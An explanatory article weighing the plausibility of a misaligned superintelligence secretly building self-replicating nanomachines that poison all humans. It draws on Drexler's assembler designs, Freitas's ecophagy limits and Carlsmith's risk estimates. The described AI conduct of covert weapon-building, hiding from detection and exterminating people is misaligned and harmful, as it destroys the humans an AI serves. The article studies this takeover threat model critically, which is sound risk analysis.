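# Nanotechnology and mass poisoning as a route to human extinction by a misaligned AI: the scenario and its plausibility

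## The scenario and the claims it depends on

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of molecules. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use it in a story about how an AI could kill every human being. In the story, a company or a government builds a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that conflict with human interests. It designs a replicator, a machine that can build a working copy of itself from materials around it, and finds a way to have the first ones built. The replicators multiply and spread across the planet unnoticed. At a set time, they all release a poison that kills everyone. The best-known version comes from a 2022 text by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and a 2025 retelling makes the poisoning more explicit.

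No such machines exist. The scenario depends on molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which programmed machines would build products by placing molecules. The charity evaluator GiveWell examined the dangers of this technology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*. GiveWell treated the technology as not yet developed, and was "highly uncertain" whether anyone could make tiny self-replicating machines able to consume the Earth's resources. It also thought that such machines would need a deliberate designer, which in this scenario is the superintelligence.

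### Molecules, proteins and natural replicators

Chemical bonds hold the atoms in a molecule together. In diamond, every carbon atom shares electrons with four neighbours in a rigid lattice. Each shared-electron link is a covalent bond, and breaking one between two carbon atoms takes about half a billionth of a billionth of a joule. Atoms that merely lie close together attract each other far more weakly. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes these attractions as at least ten times weaker than covalent bonds, and possibly thousands of times weaker.

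Proteins, which carry out most of the functions of a living cell, depend on both kinds of force. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of roughly ten to twenty-five atoms each. Covalent bonds link the amino acids, and the chain folds into a shape held together mostly by weak attractions. A protein's function depends on this shape. Some proteins speed up chemical reactions. Another, kinesin, walks along fibres inside nerve cells carrying cargo, at up to 200 steps a second.

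Cells make their proteins with the ribosome, a molecular machine of more than 100,000 atoms. A strand of messenger RNA, which carries a copy of some of the cell's genetic instructions, passes through the ribosome. Every three letters on the strand correspond to one of about twenty amino acids. Smaller molecules bring the matching amino acid, and the ribosome joins it to the growing chain. The same ribosome can make different proteins from different strands, and in this sense it is a programmable builder. It can make only proteins, but proteins can assemble other materials, such as bone and wood.

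Algae contain ribosomes, run on sunlight and can double their number in less than a day. At one doubling a day, a single cell would have about a billion descendants after thirty days, if food and space held out. Replication matters to the extinction scenario because whoever makes the first few machines does not have to make the rest.

Microscopic, solar-powered, self-copying factories are certainly possible. The dispute is over whether an engineer could greatly improve on them. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that living things are only a lower bound on what physics allows, because natural selection is a poor designer. It can only make small changes to what already exists, and each change has to be useful on its own. For example, the nerve from a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck, loops around the aorta and runs back up, a length of about fifteen feet. If a feature needs five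 genes together, and each is present in a tenth of the population, only one animal in 100,000 will have all five, which is too few for selection to favour the feature. Weakly bonded proteins also suit this process, because they often still work after a random change. An engineer could design from scratch and use stronger materials. One proposed method is mechanosynthesis, which makes chemical bonds by mechanically moving reactive molecules into position.

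This argument is persuasive in showing that cells fall short of physical limits in strength or speed, but it is less persuasive about replicators. Aeroplanes carry far more than birds and fly faster, but no aeroplane builds another out of sunlight and air, and cells are still the only working example of that ability. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that an early superintelligence could not necessarily build every machine that is possible in principle.

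### The separate claims

Short tellings hide how much has to happen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces a comparable fictional case to three boxes: a superintelligent AI, an attack with weapons that it builds, and human extinction. The same paper observes that people who discuss a sudden loss of control seldom work out concrete scenarios, because they concentrate on preventing superintelligence or aligning it. Written out in full, the nanotechnology story needs all of these to be true:

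1. A superintelligence exists and is misaligned.
2. Self-replicating machines better than living cells are physically possible.
3. The AI can design them.
4. The AI can get them built.
5. The machines spread unnoticed.
6. They reach practically everyone.
7. Nobody survives to rebuild.

Even the scenario's first premise, a misaligned superintelligence, is contested. The usual case for it rests partly on the instrumental convergence thesis, the idea that agents with very different goals would all tend to seek power, since power helps with almost any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of this thesis and argues that none establishes it in a form strong enough to support the fear of a power-seeking AI. A misaligned superintelligence remains possible, but advocates need to argue for it separately and cannot simply infer it from rising intelligence.

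The AI would also have to get its machine built, not just design it. *If Anyone Builds It* treats the design as mostly a problem of thinking and expects the experiments to be fairly short. Joseph Carlsmith is more cautious in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), an analysis of how AI systems might take power from humans. He points out that some science needs laboratories, workers and physical experiments, and that research and manufacturing can require infrastructure large enough for people to notice. This could make the scenario harder to carry out in secret, as the AI is supposed to prepare everything before anyone reacts.

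Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that every transition in a story of this kind needs its own empirical or theoretical support. Algae, for example, are good evidence that microscopic replicators can exist, but the claim that artificial ones would go undetected needs separate evidence.

### Extinction and catastrophe

Extinction is the death of every human being, so a catastrophe can be enormous and still fall far short of it. Kaj Sotala, a researcher on long-term AI risk, calls a risk catastrophic if it could cause serious global damage with ten million or more deaths, in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018). In a world of eight billion people, an event that killed 99.9 percent of them would leave eight million alive.

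Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Many people could still be alive after either of those outcomes. They argue that extinction is harder to bring about because humans live in scattered places, depend on modern infrastructure to different degrees and can sometimes adapt when institutions fail. Even if the survivors were too few or too old to have children, the species would not yet be extinct. Concluding that they would die out requires further assumptions about biology and the technology they have left.

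They write Q for the probability that humanity avoids extinction once some hazardous process F has begun. Extinction through that process then has the probability

P(F) × (1 − Q).

Most discussion of dangerous AI concerns the first factor, but much of the detail in the nanotechnology scenario concerns the second. The machines spread before they strike, then strike everywhere at once, so nobody has time to take shelter or mount a defence. These details would push Q towards zero if they held, but each is an extra claim that could be false.

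### Why a chain is less probable than its links

When an outcome needs several things to be true together, its probability is the product of the steps, where each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. For two steps:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

No probability exceeds one, so each added step lowers the product or leaves it unchanged. The whole chain therefore can't be more probable than its least probable step.

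The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates. If each of the seven claims has a 70 percent probability, given that the claims before it are true, the whole chain has a probability of about 8 percent (0.7^7), even though each step is more likely than not. If an AI able to design replicators would also be very good at getting them built and keeping them hidden, the last four probabilities might rise to 90 percent, which would raise the total to about 23 percent. The hard part is imagining that the early claims have come true and then judging the later ones afresh.

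Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six claims, each conditional on the ones before it, to estimate the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. He gave 65 percent to it becoming possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks. He gave 80 percent to strong incentives to build them, and 40 percent to safe versions being much harder to make than attractive but misaligned ones. He gave 65 percent to some systems seeking power in ways that cause more than a trillion dollars of damage, 40 percent to this growing into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humanity, and 95 percent to that being an existential catastrophe. The product is about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Neither figure measures the probability of the poisoning scenario,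 because his premises don't include nanotechnology and people could survive disempowerment.

He also listed ways this method can mislead. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises are true. They hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. The conclusion may also come true even if one of the premises is false, so the product is a lower bound on the risk. He did not think these problems were a reason to abandon the method, because an argument with only one or two premises can hide how many assumptions it depends on.

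In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities, ranging from 16 to 95 percent, and estimated a 0.4 percent chance of AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. They admitted that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but believed they had avoided two errors that could make the estimate wrong: overlooking parallel paths, and using probabilities that ignore the earlier steps. The estimate is now mainly of interest as an example of the method. It has little bearing on the extinction scenario because, as they noted, an AI would need to design deadly nanorobots only once, so low cost and wide deployment would not matter.

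Very small results need a further correction. Suppose a report puts a disaster at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues that a reader should not simply adopt the figure, because the chance of a hidden flaw in the report may be much larger than one in a billion. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is unsound) × P(unsound).

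Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the report has a one in a thousand chance of being unsound, and that the disaster would have a one in a hundred chance of happening if it were. The second term alone is then one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the published figure. The same correction applies to a critic who multiplies seven doubts about replicators together to get a tiny probability.

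### One chain among many routes

Defenders of the scenario can accept every doubt about its details and still deny that much follows from those doubts. They distinguish a conjunctive risk, in which several conditions must all hold, from a disjunctive one, in which any of several conditions is enough. A disjunctive risk is at least as probable as its most likely route. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference entry on an online forum, adds that real disasters usually mix the two. For example, a disaster might require either A and B together or C alone.

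Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* argues that AI could cause a catastrophe by many routes. He agreed with critics who object to a single story loaded with specific details, so he varied the details. An AI might escape, or its owners might release it for profit. There might be one system or many. The dangerous ability might be social manipulation, cyberwarfare or biological warfare. He thought an AI would need only the abilities required to do the damage, not full superintelligence.

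If Anyone Builds It makes a similar argument about nanotechnology. Its best guess is that a superintelligence would find some technology at least that powerful, but it calls the guess inessential, and the book's takeover story does not use atomically precise manufacturing. Under this lower-bound argument, a superintelligence could do at least as well as one named method, so refuting that method's details does not remove the danger. The website compares this to early aviation, where many designs failed but flight was still possible.

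The comparison holds for a goal that can be reached in many ways. The two sides disagree, among other things, about whether killing every human is such a goal.

Pointing to other routes to extinction protects the general argument against doubts about replicators, but not against doubts about misalignment, which affect every route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five routes share only the claim of a misaligned superintelligence, which has a probability of 70 percent, and that each route has six further steps of its own, also at 70 percent each. Any single route then has a probability of about 8 percent. If the routes are otherwise independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is about 33 percent. Lowering the probability of the shared claim to 5 percent reduces that total to about 2 percent.

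Real routes would share more than that. A defence that catches one attack early may catch others, and people in remote places may be out of reach of several. Each route to extinction also needs its own explanation of why the last survivors die, so a long list of ways to kill ten million people is not by itself a list of ways to cause extinction. Adding vague possibilities to the list, each at a few percent, can inflate the total probability, just as adding extra steps to a chain can shrink it. Sienicki and Sienicki also caution that blocking a necessary step lowers the risk from that pathway, but nobody can judge the overall risk without examining the alternatives and the weaknesses they have in common.

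## 1959 to 1992: the theory of machines that build with single molecules

Some historians date nanotechnology from the physicist Richard Feynman's lecture to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. He did not use the word, and according to Physics Today's *Richard Feynman, the futurists, and the nanotechnology initiative*, the scientific literature hardly mentioned the talk until the 1980s. The published transcript, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), distinguishes what the laws of physics allow from how to do it. Feynman said that the known laws allowed very small machines, unlike anti-gravity, and that nobody had got around to making them.

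In his best-known calculation, Feynman estimated that all the books in the world held about 10^15 bits of information. If each bit took up 100 atoms, they would fit into a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, the size of a barely visible speck of dust. He thought 100 atoms per bit was a safe estimate because DNA already stores a bit in about 50. Engineers still have not matched this density. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that a two-terabyte memory card holds one fifty-seventh as much information, in a storage element several times wider than Feynman's speck.

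Feynman also pointed out that cells manufacture substances, move about and store information, and he asked why people could not build tiny machines that did what they wanted. He suggested starting with a pair of remote-controlled mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size. These would make tools and another set of hands at one-sixteenth of normal size, and so on down. If every set made ten smaller ones, the number of sets would grow tenfold with each generation. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would need less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. These machines would not be replicators, because each generation would build a smaller one under outside control.

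He also saw that shrinking a machine changes which forces matter. Weight hardly matters at that scale, but the weak attraction between nearby molecules does, so a nut unscrewed from its bolt would stay stuck to it. The machines would also need new work at each stage to restore their precision. He could find no principle of physics against moving matter atom by atom, provided the finished arrangement was chemically stable. He joked that chemists would have learned to make any substance by then, so the physicists' method would be useless.

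### Drexler's assembler

In *Molecular engineering*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (1981) argued that people who could design proteins could use them to build molecular machinery, which could then position reactive groups of atoms precisely. In his popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986), he added the idea that molecular machines could copy themselves. Nanowerk's *Gray Goo* recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann had already shown, in the 1940s and 1950s, that self-copying machines were possible in principle if they held their own building plans and the means to follow them.

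*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's description of the assembler, his central device. It is a box with a stubby robot arm about a hundred atoms long. A reader behind the box takes instructions from a tape, and conveyors bring in energy and small groups of atoms. The arm moves each group into place on an unfinished structure, where a chemical reaction attaches it. Drexler expected an arm to manage a million operations a second, partly because some enzymes process almost a million molecules a second. He wrote that this would be as sluggish for an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one as moving an arm once a minute would be for a person.

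A replicator would need several such arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer. Drexler put the total at under 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a margin for error. If it placed a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours of repeated copying, there would be more than 68 billion machines.

This replicator floated in "a bottle of chemicals", an easier environment for it than a field or an ocean. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) said that his 1986 book had explained why sensibly designed assemblers would need specially prepared materials and would therefore be harmless. He also told GiveWell that his proposal did not include a universal assembler able to make every possible object.

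### Mechanosynthesis, step by step

In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about in a liquid or gas and collide at random. Chemists choose ingredients and conditions so that the right collisions usually lead to the right bonds, but they do not steer individual molecules. Mechanosynthesis would replace the random collisions with guided ones. A simplified version for diamond runs as follows:

1. Hydrogen atoms cover the surface of a piece of diamond and keep it from reacting. A tool whose tip binds hydrogen strongly pulls one atom away, which leaves a carbon atom ready to form a bond.
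2. A second tool arrives with a small reactive group of carbon atoms on its tip.
3. An arm holds this group against the exposed carbon atom, close enough for a bond to form.
4. The arm withdraws. If the new bond is stronger than the group's bond to the tool, the group stays on the surface.
5. Another mechanism reloads the empty tool, and the arm moves to the next site.

In a passage from 1991 that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler compared such a tool to a stapler that holds a single staple. He pointed out that two atoms in a strong, stable material are either bonded or not, so each step succeeds perfectly or fails completely. Small inaccuracies therefore don't add up as they do in ordinary machining. A failed step can still ruin the product. The group might bond to the wrong neighbour, stay on the tool or fail to bond at all. Stray molecules of air or water could also react with the tip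 first, so the smallest system in Drexler's later technical book, as Freitas and Merkle describe it, had an inert internal workspace.

### Heat and stiffness

Anything above absolute zero jiggles, and a molecular arm is small enough for this to matter. Suppose the arm behaves like a spring of stiffness k, measured in newtons of force per metre of displacement. In classical physics, heat moves its tip away from the intended position by a typical distance

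σ = √(k_B T / k),

where T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. A stiffer arm wanders less.

For a worked example, take an arm at room temperature that has to choose between sites a quarter of a nanometre apart. (A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 0.15 nanometres long.) If the tip strays more than half the distance between sites, it hits the wrong one. Counting movement in one direction only, the results are:

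| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Chance of missing the site |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | about 54 percent |
| 1 | 0.064 | about 5 percent |
| 10 | 0.020 | about one in a billion |

The last tenfold increase in stiffness turns an arm that misses once in twenty attempts into one that almost never misses. This is the main reason diamond interests Drexler. An arm of a given shape also loses stiffness in proportion to its size as it shrinks, so a molecular arm needs a very stiff material. Proteins are too flexible for this work. Drexler told GiveWell that a device made of biological molecules working in liquid might be accurate to about a nanometre, but that heat would keep it from positioning small molecules.

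*If Anyone Builds It* notes that diamond is far stronger than wood because its bonds are dense and regular, though the individual carbon bonds in wood are about as strong. The regularity also makes a diamond part easier to model than a folded protein, but it makes diamond brittle, because a regular crystal can break all at once. Drexler's designs used diamond and other very stiff, strongly bonded materials, which advocates call diamondoid. According to Freitas and Merkle, one proposed arm had about four million atoms, excluding its base, controls and power supply.

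### What a conservative design can prove

Drexler developed the technical case in a 1991 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and then in the book *Nanosystems* (1992). The first part of the book covers the physics of heat, friction, placement errors, radiation damage and mechanosynthesis. In the second part, he uses that physics to design gears, bearings, pumps, computers and finally whole factories. According to GiveWell, the capabilities he proposed included positioning reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres, carrying out more than a million operations a second per device and assembling a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds (about 2.8 hours).

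These claims depend on an unusual method, which Drexler called theoretical applied science. He looked for designs simple enough to analyse with known physics, rather than trying to predict what engineers would eventually build. He made pessimistic assumptions where he was unsure and checked whether each design still worked. If it did, the best possible machine had to be at least that good.

His computer designs, for example, used sliding diamond rods, which were easier to analyse in 1992 than electronics at the same scale. *If Anyone Builds It* reports that four years later, Drexler and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a different design and estimated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, although their analysis was less cautious. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler also assumed that a single hit of radiation would disable a machine. A design that works under that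 assumption should also work if the machine is tougher.

The radiation assumption is cautious for showing that a machine would work, because it makes that harder to show. But it also makes replicators look slower, because they seem to need heavy shielding, so someone who used it to work out the fastest possible spread could understate the danger. *If Anyone Builds It* finds this problem in a later calculation of how quickly replicators could consume living things.

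The method is logically sound, because one workable design is enough to show that a machine is possible, while showing that it is impossible requires ruling out every design. Wide margins help against known difficulties such as heat, but they help less against difficulties nobody has thought of or reactions that do not go as the model predicts. A machine with thousands of kinds of parts has many places where such problems could occur. The economist Robin Hanson wrote in *My Critique Of Drexler* that little in *Nanosystems* was likely to be very wrong, though he criticised *Radical Abundance*, then Drexler's latest book, and several earlier ones for going well beyond physical science.

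A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences was more reserved in 2006. As GiveWell recounts, it found no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not think they could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of future systems. The committee said his work was hard to judge because it fit neither conventional science, which seeks new knowledge, nor conventional engineering, which designs things that people can build fairly soon. It recommended funding experiments.

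Even a perfect analysis of a finished machine would not explain how to build the first one, because the first diamondoid arm would have to be made without the help of another. The third part of *Nanosystems* works backwards from an advanced factory through simpler systems to devices that chemists might make in solution. Richard Jones, a physicist whom GiveWell interviewed, thought it completely unclear how anyone would get from soft, biological machines to hard ones, but he could not rule it out on technical grounds. *Nanofactory*, a page on a website promoting the technology, calls the book a "preliminary case" and lists four capabilities that engineers would still need to develop, beginning with diamond mechanosynthesis. Laboratory work since 2003 has tested some of these capabilities.

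Nanosystems is evidence that machines stronger and faster than cells are physically possible, but it is much weaker evidence that an AI could get one built.

### Fifty doublings

Suppose a replicator has a mass of 10^-15 kilograms, roughly that of a bacterium, and that the total doubles every hour. After n hours the mass is

10^-15 kg × 2^n.

Since 2^50 is about 10^15, the total mass reaches a kilogram after about 50 doublings, or just over two days. It would be only about a gram after 40 hours, and half of the final kilogram would appear in the last hour. Starting with a machine a thousand times heavier would shorten this by only about ten hours.

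The doubling time matters more. At the 17 minutes given in Engines of Creation, 50 doublings take about 14 hours. Nanosystems proposed production systems that could double in under 10,000 seconds, and 50 doublings at 10,000 seconds each would take almost six days. A doubling time of an hour is plausible by Drexler's figures, but only if the machine has several arms. A diamondoid object of 10^-15 kilograms contains about 50 billion atoms, so one arm that places a million atoms a second would need 14 hours to make a copy.

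The calculation assumes that energy arrives as fast as the machines can use it. If they made solid carbon from carbon dioxide, they would need at least the energy that burning the carbon releases, about 33 million joules per kilogram. Making the last half-kilogram in an hour would therefore take at least 4.5 kilowatts, about as much as two electric kettles use. The power needed would also double every hour. Machines that ran on sunlight would stop at night, and they would begin to shade one another as they multiplied.

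It also assumes an endless supply of raw material. In the bottle of chemicals, someone has already made the ingredients and brought them to the machine. If Anyone Builds It argues that replicators could instead take what they need from the air, as trees take carbon for wood. This is possible in principle, but air contains little carbon. Collecting one kilogram would take all the carbon dioxide in about 5,000 cubic metres of air. A machine that gathers and refines its own materials also needs more parts than one that receives them, and it has to copy those parts too.

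If a machine needed every atom in place to work, errors could stop replication altogether. If each of 50 billion placements has a one in a billion chance of failing, an average copy contains 50 mistakes, and the chance of a perfect copy is practically zero. At one in a hundred billion, about 60 percent of copies would be perfect. Designers could include spare parts, tolerate some faults or check the work as it goes, and Nanosystems discusses redundancy and systems that stop when they make an error. Occasional failed copies would only delay growth. If half the copies worked and the rest did nothing, reaching a kilogram would take about 85 hours instead of 50.

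Bacteria meet all these requirements. Under ideal conditions, some double every 20 minutes and could in theory grow from a single cell to a kilogram in about 17 hours. They never cover the planet, because they run out of food and other organisms eat them. The calculation assumes ideal conditions throughout and gives no estimate of how long they would last.

### From free-living replicators to factories

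Drexler himself warned in 1986, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote, that artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the time could crowd out real plants and fill the biosphere with inedible foliage. Tough artificial "bacteria" that ate almost anything could spread like pollen and reduce the living world to dust within days. He concluded that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accidents with replicating assemblers. Like the later AI scenario, his warning involves rapid spread through the air and too little time to respond, but the replicators cause damage by outcompeting or consuming living things rather than by poisoning them.

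This fate, popularly called grey goo, took up only two paragraphs and a footnote of Engines of Creation, according to Nanowerk, but it became the book's most famous idea. Drexler later said that further study had changed his view of how to manufacture things. He wrote in 2006 that there was "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", because the desktop factories he had described in Nanosystems would be far simpler and more efficient.

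In such a nanofactory, fixed machinery would receive prepared chemicals, make small parts and join them into larger ones. Production could still grow exponentially, because one factory could make the pieces of another. Drexler expected a ten-kilogram factory to make ten kilograms of products in hours or less. But a desktop factory would need chemicals, power and instructions from outside, and a small piece removed from it would do nothing.

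The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, a group that studied the technology's consequences, listed what a free-living replicator would need besides its fabricating machinery. Freitas and Merkle quote the list: a way to move through the environment, a shell against chemicals and ultraviolet light, complete blueprints and computers to read them, and a metabolism that could break down whatever materials it found. The replicator would have to fit all of this into one tiny package. The group thought that molecular manufacturing could not create grey goo by accident, but that the laws of physics did not appear to rule out making it on purpose.

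In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix took much the same position. They wrote that people could use advanced nanotechnology to build dangerous replicators only "with great difficulty and little incentive", and that ordinary weapons were the greater concern. Freitas and Merkle replied that somebody might still build a machine even if it is undesirable, inefficient and unnecessary.

Drexler's change of design is therefore a strong argument against an accident in a well-run industry, but a weaker one against the extinction scenario. A misaligned superintelligence that wanted everyone dead would have an incentive, which human manufacturers lack, to build machines that can survive alone outdoors. Building them would still be difficult, and Nanosystems helps with that less than its place in the argument suggests, because its most detailed designs are for factories that someone supplies and protects,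 which are a different engineering problem.

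## 2000 to 2008: fears of self-replicating machines and the first calculated limits

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine published *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species. He traced his worry to a meeting with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in the autumn of 1998. His main concern, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), was destructive self-replication. Unlike a conventional weapon, which does its damage once, something that copies itself can do far more harm than the original release, whether that release was deliberate or accidental.

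Joy gave a warning rather than a calculation. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, attempted the calculation the same month.

### Freitas's starting assumptions

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, asked how quickly self-replicating machines could turn the living world into copies of themselves. He called this process ecophagy, which he considered a more proper name for the grey goo problem. He thought it highly unlikely to happen purely by accident, because a machine able to digest every kind of living matter would have to meet so many requirements at once that developing it would take long, deliberate effort.

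Freitas's replicators are made mainly of diamondoid, so they need a lot of carbon. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10^15 kilograms of carbon, roughly 23 percent of their total weight, and can also serve as fuel. Ordinary rock contains very little carbon and hardly any usable energy. Freitas therefore worried more about replicators consuming forests and animals than about them consuming the Earth's crust.

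He estimated that the smallest workable replicator would have about 70 million atoms, including two of Drexler's four-million-atom arms and a simple computer. It might copy itself in 100 seconds, ten times faster than the replicator in Engines of Creation. At that rate, the descendants of a single machine would use up all the carbon in living things in 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. This assumes that every new machine has food and fuel beside it and that the heat they all produce disappears. Most of the paper is about what happens without those assumptions.

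### Food, fuel and distance

A replicator can't finish a copy of itself until it has gathered enough of its scarcest ingredient. Freitas compared three published designs for diamondoid parts with the composition of the human body and of rock, and found that sulphur was the worst bottleneck. It makes up 4 to 8 percent of the designs by weight but only 0.2 percent of the body, so gathering enough of it could make copying take up to 41 times as long. A 100-second copy would then take more than an hour. This limit is specific to those early designs.

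Fuel would be plentiful at first. Living matter on land holds about 10^8 joules per square metre, at least ten times as much as visible sunlight delivers in an eight-hour day. But diamond stores more energy than the wood or protein the machines would make it from, so Freitas thought they might run out of chemical energy before using all the carbon. Plants would also grow back, and he estimated that replicators would have to remove between 0.4 and 10 percent of all living matter each year to outpace the regrowth.

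Distance would also limit how fast the machines could spread. Machines drifting on the wind at ten metres a second would take about a month to cover the planet from one place. Freitas did not treat this as a firm limit, because there could be more than one starting point.

### Why fast replication would be hot

Waste heat sets a stricter limit. Breaking and remaking chemical bonds gives off heat, and faster work gives it off faster. The Earth gets rid of heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more as it warms. At a steady temperature T,

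P_sun + P_machines = A ε σ T^4.

Here P_sun is the sunlight that the surface absorbs (1.75 × 10^17 watts in Freitas's calculation), P_machines is the heat from the replicators, A is the Earth's surface area, ε measures how well the surface radiates and σ is a physical constant. If the machines give off a total of E joules, the shortest time in which they can finish without pushing the temperature above T is

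t = E / (A ε σ T^4 − P_sun).

Freitas applied this formula to the last round of copying, when the population doubles for the final time. His results depend heavily on how much energy the machines waste for each kilogram they build:

| Average warming | Shortest last round at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Shortest last round at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 4°C | about 19 months | about 14 hours |
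| 19°C | about 4 months | about 3 hours |
| 92°C (water boils) | about 12 days | about 17 minutes |

Freitas thought 100 megajoules was the more realistic figure for machines that could digest living matter. For comparison, plants and other organisms take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. Drexler had argued that nearly reversible chemistry might in theory waste only 0.1 megajoules, but Freitas knew of no design that came close. He concluded that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only 4°C would need about 20 months to consume the living world.

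That figure looks too long by the paper's own numbers. The calculation assumes 100 megajoules for every kilogram of living matter, or about 5 × 10^23 joules in total. Freitas also estimated that burning the entire biosphere would release about 10^23 joules, a fifth as much. If living matter were the machines' only fuel, they could not give off more heat than that, and at 4°C of warming they would finish in about four months. The smaller amount of energy would still be enough to build most of the machines that the available carbon allows.

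The answer is still months rather than hours if the machines waste roughly as much energy as Freitas expected. This condition matters for the extinction scenario because a superintelligence is assumed to be better than human engineers at reducing such waste. Heat sets a limit at any given efficiency, but nobody has shown how efficient the best possible replicator would be.

Heat would also end exponential growth early. Freitas calculated that machines able to copy themselves in 100 seconds would have to slow down once they weighed a thousandth of one percent of all living matter, if they were to keep the warming below about 19°C. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months instead of less than half an hour.

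Fast replicators would be easy to notice, because they would raise temperatures by 4°C in under two years, and faster machines would run hotter. Replicators slow enough that their heat went unnoticed would need many years, and Freitas thought people could still find them by sampling soil, water and air. He reached similar conclusions about replicators that first multiplied away from living things. On bare rock, a shortage of energy would slow them, and they would need about 2.6 years to match the weight of life on land. On the seabed, they would warm the water measurably before they had used a billionth of the ocean's carbon.

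Every case he examined appeared to allow early detection, but only with "vigilant monitoring". He recommended continuous infrared surveillance by satellite, a long-term research programme on defences and an immediate international moratorium on building non-biological artificial life that can forage.

### Airborne replicators and MIRI's correction

The fastest scenario in the paper involves airborne replicators that take carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. Freitas calculated that the smallest such machine would copy itself in about 46 minutes, and that its descendants could darken the whole sky in two days if they did not first have to spread around the world. Instruments of the time could detect a 1 percent loss of sunlight, but that loss would occur only three and a half hours before complete darkness. By then the machines would be shading one another, so their growth would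 no longer be exponential, and they would need another 72 days to use up the remaining carbon in the air.

If Anyone Builds It relies on this calculation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, produced the website's supplement on nanotechnology in 2025. Its main text claims that Freitas's machines could black out the sky in less than three days "while also consuming the entire biosphere". This claim combines two separate results. Freitas's two-day figure is only for darkening the sky. Plants would eventually die in the dark, but his airborne machines would not consume them in that time.

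In a footnote, MIRI argues that Freitas was wrong to treat his figures as an upper limit on speed. It says he assigned most of a replicator's mass to shielding because he relied on the cautious assumption about radiation in Nanosystems, which MIRI calls false. MIRI calls his result a "middling estimate" and suggests that the true minimum time to consume the biosphere, starting from one replicator, might be three hours or thirty days, but almost surely not three years.

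As the footnote says, Freitas gave the airborne machines enough shielding to prevent ultraviolet light from breaking even one bond, and the shield makes up about 99 percent of each machine's volume. He also tried a tougher version that could survive a hundred broken bonds. Among machines that copy themselves only once before failing, the tougher one was about a quarter smaller, so it would take about a quarter less time to copy. With no shield, his formula cuts the time to darken the sky from two days to about eleven hours. The wind would need a month to carry machines around the world from one place, and that delay would then matter far more than the shielding.

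The correction doesn't affect the heat limit, which makes no assumption about shielding and which the footnote doesn't discuss. By Freitas's numbers, machines that consumed the biosphere in MIRI's three hours would boil water unless they wasted only about a hundredth of the energy he expected. MIRI is therefore right that Freitas did not establish a maximum speed, but for the consumption of living things, the machines' efficiency is a bigger uncertainty than their shielding.

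### Noticing replicators and stopping them

Detection would help only if somebody could act on it. Freitas proposed clearing airborne replicators from the atmosphere with a planet-wide net of very fine mesh. Non-replicating robots would carry the net aloft in 88-kilogram loads from a million sites, and one sweep would take about 24 hours. These robots would be about as advanced as the machines they were catching, and they would have to be ready beforehand.

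Within weeks, Hal Finney (2000), a programmer who took part in online discussions of future technology, responded in *Freitas on Gray Goo*. He thanked Freitas for bringing hard numbers to a debate that had too often been about generalities, but he had several concerns. One was that the proposed global protection would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, so grey goo could destroy the world many times over before anybody finished building it. Robert Bradbury (2000), in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, strongly disagreed and replied that existing sensors were more than good enough to detect very small hot spots. This is a reasonable answer about detection, but it doesn't address what people would do after finding a hot spot.

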